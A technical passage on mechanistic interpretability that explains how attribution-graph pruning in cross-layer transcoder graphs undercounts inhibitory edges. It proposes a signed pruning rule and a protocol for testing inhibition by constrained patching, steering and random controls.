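
### Strong inhibition gets too little credit

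An inhibitor's share of the input also understates how much it changes an active feature. If a target receives excitation $E$ and inhibition $I$, the inhibition has a share of $I/(E+I)$. Removing it would raise the target's activation by a proportion of $I/(E-I)$, which is always larger. Take a target with a threshold of 1.0, no bias and an excitation of 4.0:

| Inhibition | Share of the target's input | Activation | Increase if the inhibition is removed |
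|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 2.9 | 42% | 1.1 | 264% |
| 3.2 | No node, so no share | 0 | From 0 to 4.0 |

As the inhibition grows from 1.0 to 2.9, the increase becomes eight times as large, but the share only about doubles. Inhibition slightly above 2.9 turns the target off, and the default graph attributes none of this effect to the inhibitor.

An active feature without a positive bias must receive more excitation than inhibition, so inhibition makes up less than half of its input. A random walk moving backwards from such a feature is therefore more likely to follow an excitatory edge than an inhibitory one. Inhibition can make up half or more of the input to an output node, because a logit can be negative.

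The score does not depend on the target's threshold. Suppose two targets each receive +4.0 and −0.5, so both have a preactivation of 3.5 and both inhibitors have a share of 11%. If the first target has a threshold of 1.0, the inhibition would have to reach 3.0 to silence it. If the second has a threshold of 3.4, an inhibition of 0.6 would be enough. The second inhibitor is very close to silencing its target, but its edge has the same share as the first.

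Excitatory edges have the same problem. In the second target, losing 0.1 of excitation would also silence the feature, so even a small positive input may be essential. A score that accounted for thresholds would have to estimate how close each feature is to switching on or off. The current calculation avoids this by treating the graph as linear.

### Suppressed tokens count for little

Influence always means influence on the output nodes, so the choice of these nodes affects every score in the graph. With the default settings Hanna and colleagues describe, the graph has only one output node if a single token has at least 95% of the probability.

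Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 96%, a rival 2% and all other tokens 2% combined. One feature contributes −3.0 to the rival's logit and nothing to the others. Without this feature, the rival's odds against every other token would be about 20 times higher, so its probability would rise to 29% and the top token's would fall to 69%. Despite this large effect, the feature has no edge to the graph's only output node, which is for the top token. Unless the feature affects the top token in some other way, its influence is zero and the algorithm deletes it.

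Adding an output node for the rival helps only a little, because the pruning algorithm weights each output by its probability, which falls as the model suppresses the token more successfully. If the feature supplies 30% of the rival's total input, this edge adds 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 to the feature's influence. The same share of the preferred token's input would add 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.288, or 48 times as much.

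Attributing to the difference between two logits avoids this. In a graph for the preferred token minus the rival, the feature's edge of −3.0 to the rival becomes an edge of +3.0 to the only output node. It gets full weight and would remain even if the algorithm set all negative edges to zero. Using the difference also gives a larger share of the input to features that distinguish the two tokens. Suppose one group of features adds 4.0 to both "basketball" and "football", and another adds 2.0 to "basketball" and subtracts 1.0 from "football". The second group supplies a third of the input in a graph for "basketball" alone, but all of it in a graph for the difference.

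Circuit-tracer supports such targets, so contrastive pruning is already available, but it helps only with inhibition of the rival token. If one of two features earlier in the model suppresses the other, the edge between them is still negative, and the algorithm treats it as before.

### How much pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with the default thresholds typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, although the exact figures depend on prompt length. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

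We can use these two figures to estimate how many edges pruning removes between surviving nodes. Keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves about a hundredth of the possible pairs. If the surviving nodes were originally connected about as densely as the rest, the node cut alone would reduce the number of edges by a factor of 100. The edge cut must then account for another factor of five, so it deletes roughly four out of five edges between surviving nodes. These edges carry only about 2% of the remaining influence, so most of them must be weak. But one feature could still slightly inhibit another even if the pruned graph shows no edge between them.

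Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four different thresholds. They scored the results by completeness, the influence-weighted share of the nodes' inputs that the graph explains, and counted the inputs from deleted nodes as unexplained:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
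| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04, while going from 90% to 80% removes 82 nodes and lowers it by 0.13. For someone interested in inhibition, the 90% graph may be a better starting point than the default, since its 137 nodes are still few enough for a person to examine.

Completeness doesn't depend on the sign of an edge, so the table can't show how much of the loss is inhibition. If a target has many weak inhibitors and a few strong exciters, pruning could remove most of its inhibition with little effect on the score.

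### Getting the signs back

The last step of the published pseudocode multiplies the scaled matrix $\bar A$ by a mask of edges to keep and builds the pruned graph from the result. Every weight in that graph is positive and represents a share of the target's input instead of the edge's actual value. Drawing this graph directly would show every inhibitory edge as excitatory.

The signs are easy to recover, because the mask records which edges survived. A programmer can apply the mask to the original weights or look up each surviving edge in the original graph. Ameisen and colleagues must restore the signs somewhere, since their interactive display shows negative edges.

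Circuit-tracer's attribution step returns an unpruned graph with the matrix of direct effects. The library prunes this graph later, when the user creates the display files. The command-line version can also save the raw graph, according to the documentation for version 0.5.0 of the library by Hanna and colleagues. Researchers who write their own analysis code can use the raw graph to check the sign of any edge and to list all the negative inputs to a feature, including those that pruning removed. Sorting these inputs by weight takes almost no computing time, so this is probably the easiest way to recover inhibition that the display leaves out.

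### Edges that nobody computes

The raw graph isn't always complete. To save backward passes on longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph backwards from the output. They compute the inputs to the output nodes, estimate which features have the most influence, compute the inputs to those features, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. Features they have not yet explored count as errors.

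If the process stops before it reaches a feature, the raw data contains no edges into that feature. An inhibitor that acts only on such features has an estimated influence of zero, so it gets no priority for exploration either. Unlike pruned edges, which someone can look up later, these missing edges would need a new calculation.

Version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer limits feature nodes to 7,500 by default. A prompt would reach this limit at about 85 tokens with 88 active features per token, as in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, and at about 32 tokens with 235 per token, as in the largest Haiku CLT. Many chat prompts are longer than that. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses a much higher limit of 100,000.

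### Settings in later work

Later papers have mostly kept the algorithm but changed the thresholds. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of five languages and used circuit-tracer to compare how they process each language. The table sets their thresholds beside others:

| Work | Nodes | Edges |
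|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 80% of influence | 98% of influence |
| Circuit-tracer 0.5.0, defaults | 80%, from at most 7,500 features | 98% |
| Hanna and colleagues, example code | 80% | 95% |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 80% | 95% |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | No influence score | Deletes edges below a fixed size |

Lowering the edge threshold from 98% to 95% raises the share of influence carried by edges below the cut from 2% to 5%. In one figure, Harrasse and colleagues show graphs pruned at 50%, far below any threshold in the completeness table. Those graphs may be enough to show which languages share features, but they would be a poor test of whether features for one language suppress words in another, because even moderately strong inhibitors could be missing.

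*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* instead deletes every edge whose absolute weight is below a small constant, without considering paths to the output. This rule treats positive and negative edges equally, and it keeps a strong inhibitory edge even if the target has little influence on the output. But raw weights are hard to compare between targets. With a cut-off of 0.1, the rule would delete an edge of −0.05 that supplies a quarter of its target's input, but keep an edge of −0.2 that supplies half a percent.

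*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* presents a framework of that name for CLTs that prunes earlier, selecting features by attribution before anyone interprets them. This avoids labelling features that are irrelevant to the behaviour under study, but it also makes the selection rule more important. If the rule discards an inhibitor, that feature never gets a label, so a researcher who later searches the labels for possible suppressors will not find it.

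### What a high rank can tell us

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, provide some evidence on how much a feature's influence reveals about its role. They computed CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", then grouped the features by how they responded to related prompts. To test the groups, they tried to change the model's answer from one entity to another by suppressing the features related to the first entity, such as a city and its state, and amplifying those related to the second.

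A baseline changed the most influential features regardless of group, using enough of them to match the total influence of the grouped features. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, changing the grouped features produced the intended answer in 72.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the baseline. In three other domains (books, products and paintings), the success rates were 18.9% to 77.8% for the grouped features and 1.1% to 7.1% for the baseline.

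The comparison somewhat favours the groups, because the test swaps concepts and the groups are based on concepts. Many highly influential features probably do the same job for every state, such as recognising that the question asks for a capital, so amplifying them wouldn't favour one city over another. Even so, the results show that a feature can rank highly without determining which answer the model gives. Birardi and Paulo did not examine signs, so their results can't be used to judge whether the ranking also misses important inhibitors.

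Their Dallas example also shows how much selection happens after automatic pruning. At their threshold, the graph has 1,182 features. A hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia for the same prompt uses 21 features in five groups, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. A person looking for what produced an answer may well leave out features that opposed it, so a published diagram could lack inhibition that the pruned graph still contained.

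### A score that separates the signs

None of these papers reports how many negative edges pruning removes, and nobody seems to have published a pruning rule for transcoder graphs that handles the two signs separately. The effect would be simple to measure by comparing the number and total weight of negative edges before and after pruning in graphs for a set of prompts, using positive edges as a baseline. If inhibition tends to consist of many weak edges, it should lose a larger share of its weight than excitation does.

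A signed rule would need only a small change to the existing calculation. Let $\bar S$ be the same scaled matrix as $\bar A$, but with the original signs restored. Adding up its paths gives

$$C = (I-\bar S)^{-1} - I$$

A path with an odd number of negative edges is negative in $C$, but all paths are positive in $B$. The total strength of the paths that promote the target is therefore half of $B + C$, and that of the paths that suppress it is half of $B - C$.

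In the earlier example with cancelling paths, $s$ has an entry of 0.7 in $B$ and 0.1 in $C$, so its promoting influence is 0.4 and its suppressing influence is 0.3, which matches its two roles. The algorithm could then rank nodes separately by each kind of influence and keep the top of both lists. In the example with three sources, the inhibitor would be the only node in the suppressing list, so its place in the graph would no longer depend on how it ranks against the exciters.

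Ranking nodes only by their net influence, $C$, would be worse than keeping two lists, because a feature with strong promoting and suppressing paths of equal size would score zero and be pruned. Two lists would make the graph somewhat larger and would still miss silenced features, effects on attention and normalization, and tokens without output nodes. They would also carry over any inhibition that exists only in the transcoder, so a negative edge that a better pruning rule keeps still needs a test in the original model.

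## Testing an inhibitory edge by intervention

If a source inhibits a target, removing the source should raise the target, and strengthening the source should lower it. The edge weight also predicts by how much. Multiplying the source's activation by a factor $M$ should change its direct contribution to the target's preactivation by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$$

For an edge of −1.5, removing the source ($M=0$) should raise the preactivation by 1.5, and doubling it ($M=2$) should lower it by 1.5. If the source also excites a feature that feeds the target, the total effect can have the opposite sign, so predictions should sum the effects along all paths.

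Researchers choose a new activation for the source feature and change the original model's MLP outputs to match. This is awkward with a cross-layer feature because the feature writes to many layers.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Subtracting the source's output at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid this method. Suppose a source in layer 2 contributes −1.0 to a target in layer 4 through its output at layer 2, and −0.5 through its output at layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP may produce the −0.5 only in response to layer 2's output. Removing the source's output at layer 2 then also cancels the −0.5, and subtracting its output at layer 3 cancels it again. The target rises by 2.0 instead of 1.5, and the excess can grow over more layers.

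*Constrained patching* prevents this. The researchers take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, change the source's contribution at every layer in a chosen range, and hold the MLP outputs in that range at the resulting values. The change at layer 2 can't affect the layer 3 MLP's output, so the target rises by 1.5. After the last layer of the range, which they call the *intervention layer*, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

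A short range of layers leaves out part of what the source writes, but a long one overwrites the reactions that the researchers want to observe. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of steering the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the range. A range that covered every remaining layer would leave no MLP free to respond, so the experiment couldn't test how the model reacts.

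*Iterative patching* recalculates the CLT features inside the range, so they can respond to the change. The result includes indirect effects within the range, but only as the CLT computes them, and errors can compound with repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing edges.

### Why a direct edge almost always passes

When attention is frozen, passing this test is weak evidence for a direct edge. The edge weight is computed from the source's decoder vectors, the attention patterns and the target's encoder vector, and the experiment uses the same three things. Ameisen and colleagues write that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that agreement is guaranteed if the intervention layer is the target's own layer.

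An inhibition that exists only in the CLT, such as one that stops a U.S. cities feature from activating on New York, would therefore also pass the test.

The indirect effects are the informative part of the experiment. Suppose a source inhibits feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of some token. Removing the source raises B almost automatically, but C and the logit rise only if the original model's later layers respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues note that mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm the direct effects, or the indirect effects might not exist in the original model.

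For this reason, they treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument. When researchers replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A CLT that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. The check is only partly independent, because the manipulated features came from the CLT.

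A negative edge directly into a logit needs the same caution as an edge between features. If the patching range extends to the last layer, the logit changes mostly by construction. A better test leaves several layers unpatched between the intervention and the output.

### What the validation studies measured

In their broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two, and measured how the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with each source feature's influence on each target in the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

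This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to each other, but it doesn't test the signs. Influence is unsigned, so the researchers took the absolute value of each change. A target that was predicted to rise by 30% but fell by 30% would count as a match. They also divided each change by the target's original activation, which is impossible for a target that was inactive. The study therefore provides no evidence about features that were completely suppressed until an ablation activated them. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because the method nearly guarantees the direct effects on targets within or just after the patching range.

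Their test of effects on the output has the same limitation, because it used the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each ablation, which is never negative. Chen and colleagues report higher correlations for their method, UNPACK, but for whole components instead of features. Across 156 knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 for signals into attention layers and 0.90 for signals into MLPs. The effect they measured was the change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text), so this doesn't test whether one feature inhibits another either.

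Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They perturbed both in the same way at a single token, either by changing an earlier feature or by adding a random direction or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. They then compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement grew much worse over further layers.

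These two figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. So after one layer, the changes in the models seem to differ mainly in direction, and the large differences in size build up later. Larger CLTs had worse errors in size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a smaller squared error after one layer, but errors in the largest per-layer transcoders then grew slightly faster.

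The cosine similarity gives a rough estimate of how often the two models agree on whether a target rose or fell. For a target whose encoder vector points in a random direction, a similarity of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) means they would agree about 80% of the time. At 0.5, they would agree about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement should be higher for targets with strong edges, because their encoder vectors line up with the change. For weak inhibitory edges to targets many layers away, the predicted sign may not be much better than a guess.

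The closest published test of edge signs is by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They built graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from sparse autoencoders, including a kind whose features describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. For each of the 40 highest-weighted edges in a graph, they added a unit vector along the source's decoder direction throughout its turn and checked whether the target's preactivation moved in the direction given by the edge's sign. Over 36,000 interventions, the signs matched almost 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph.

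This result is limited evidence about inhibition. If "highest-weighted" means most positive, few or none of the tested edges were inhibitory. The edges are gradients, which should predict the effects of small changes well, but removing a feature is usually a larger change than adding a vector of length one. The graphs also contain no transcoders, so the test can't show whether a CLT introduces inhibition that is absent from the original model.

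*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the predicted and measured effects of ablating single features in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient-based predictions had the right sign far more often than predictions based on probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's activations). These results, too, are about autoencoder features, not edges between transcoder features.

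Nobody seems to have published how often interventions confirm the sign of negative edges in CLT graphs. The evidence for particular inhibitory circuits comes from case studies, such as the interventions on known-entity features that made Haiku refuse or make up an answer.

### When removing an inhibitor changes nothing

A failed test doesn't prove that an edge is wrong, because the rest of the model may compensate. Other inhibitors may keep the target suppressed, or previously inactive components may become active and counteract the change. Constrained patching stops MLPs within the patched range from reacting this way, but not later ones.

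Ablating features that affect a language model's output often leaves its answer unchanged. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies autoencoder features in GPT-2 that each support a particular name as the next word. On prompts where a feature's name was the answer, ablating that feature reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name in the sentence by an average of 0.67. The average difference without ablation was 3.71. With fifteen such features ablated together, the model still preferred the correct name on 98% of prompts.

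Transcoder features can be just as hard to test by removal. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated the most active transcoder features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model during a translation task. The outputs were "quite robust", and the researchers could identify causal components for only seven words, including "dog" and "love".

Both studies looked at features that promote something, but redundant inhibitors cause the same problem. Researchers can ablate a group of similar inhibitors together, but the result supports a claim about the group, not about any single edge.

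### Driving a feature below zero

Another response to weak effects is to use a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation instead of zero. In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues found that steering the "say _A" group with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while a factor of −5 had a visible one. The group contains one feature, compared with six in the "say D_" group, and acts on the output indirectly. More generally, they suspect that strong steering makes up for the parts of a mechanism that their interventions miss.

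Negative factors cause a particular problem for inhibition. An activation is never negative in the CLT, so a negative factor puts the source in a state that it never reaches by itself. It turns an inhibitor into an exciter. The table shows what this does to two targets that both have a threshold of 1.0 and receive −1.5 from the same source. The first also receives +4.0 from other features, and the second receives nothing else:

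| Factor on the source | Activation of the excited target | Activation of the target with no excitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 4.0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| −5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The second target stays inactive when the source is removed, so inhibition from the source was not needed to keep it silent. With a factor of −5, the target becomes strongly active, which a researcher might mistake for evidence that the source had been suppressing it. A factor of zero is therefore the cleanest test of whether inhibition kept a feature silent. Negative factors can still show that the weight between the two features is negative, and they may help show how the effect spreads to later features.

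Stronger steering isn't always more effective. In their entity swaps, Birardi and Paulo used a factor of −2 to suppress features and +20 to amplify them. When a swap failed, they tried other amplification factors. The successful factors clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below their default of 20. Factors of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes on 80 pairs that had nearly succeeded. At 200, one token from the amplified features typically dominated the output.

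### A test protocol

No single study fully tests an inhibitory edge, but methods from several studies can be combined. The first step is to write down which features and tokens should rise, which should fall and which should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before they measure any effects. Fixing the patching range in advance, or reporting the results for every range, also helps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect, which tends to make a circuit look stronger.

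A single striking result can be a coincidence. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but Haiku answered 91.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) offers a useful design for testing a suppression claim. The researchers look for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. If these features help the model avoid such sentences, ablating them should make the sentences more likely and leave the probability of well-formed ones nearly unchanged. They compare the results with those from ablating an equal number of random features, and use a one-sided test because they predicted the direction beforehand.

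The targets should include features that are inactive on the prompt. Candidates can come from a contrastive prompt or from a search for features that are one ablation away from being active. It's better to record their preactivations than their activations, as Der and colleagues did, because removing one of two redundant inhibitors can raise the target's preactivation while leaving it inactive. That increase helps reveal the redundancy, but it doesn't validate the edge, since the direct effect on the preactivation is nearly automatic.

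Researchers should then both weaken and strengthen the source, using prompts where the target's activation can change in the expected direction. Hanna and Ameisen did this for features that promote a planned word in Qwen-3 models. They set the features to zero on prompts a model got right and raised them to five times their usual activation on prompts it got wrong. For an inhibitor, the matching test would remove the source where the target is weak or inactive and strengthen it where the target is active.

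Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the interventions while freezing all the model's other features, to separate direct effects from indirect ones. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now did harm as often as it helped, so these features seem to work largely through others. If an inhibitor's effect on the output persists under this kind of freezing, the inhibitor probably acts on the output directly, and the proposed target may not matter much.

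The whole experiment should also be repeated with attention free to change. The comparison can reveal effects that a frozen graph omits, such as those of the colour features that redirected Haiku's concordance heads:

| Attention frozen | Attention free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Later features and output change as predicted | Same result | The inhibition works through the path in the graph, and attention doesn't undo it |
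| Change as predicted | Little or no change | Changes in attention compensate for the loss of the inhibitor |
| Little or no change | Change as predicted | The source inhibits mainly by moving attention |

Birardi and Paulo let attention vary in all 44,596 of their interventions. They consider a positive result stronger evidence when attention can vary, because the method no longer forces some of the direct effects.

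Random controls matter most when the predicted effect is a decrease. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo also changed a random set of features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. On US states, the random sets produced the intended answer in 0.7% of cases, far less often than the labelled features did. But in three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did.

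Almost any large disturbance can lower a token's probability, so a drop when an inhibitor is strengthened is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing if a specific target rises when its inhibitor is removed but not when random features are removed. Ideally, the random features also write vectors of similar length to the inhibitor's. Otherwise, the difference could come from the size of the disturbance, for example through its effect on the normalization denominator.
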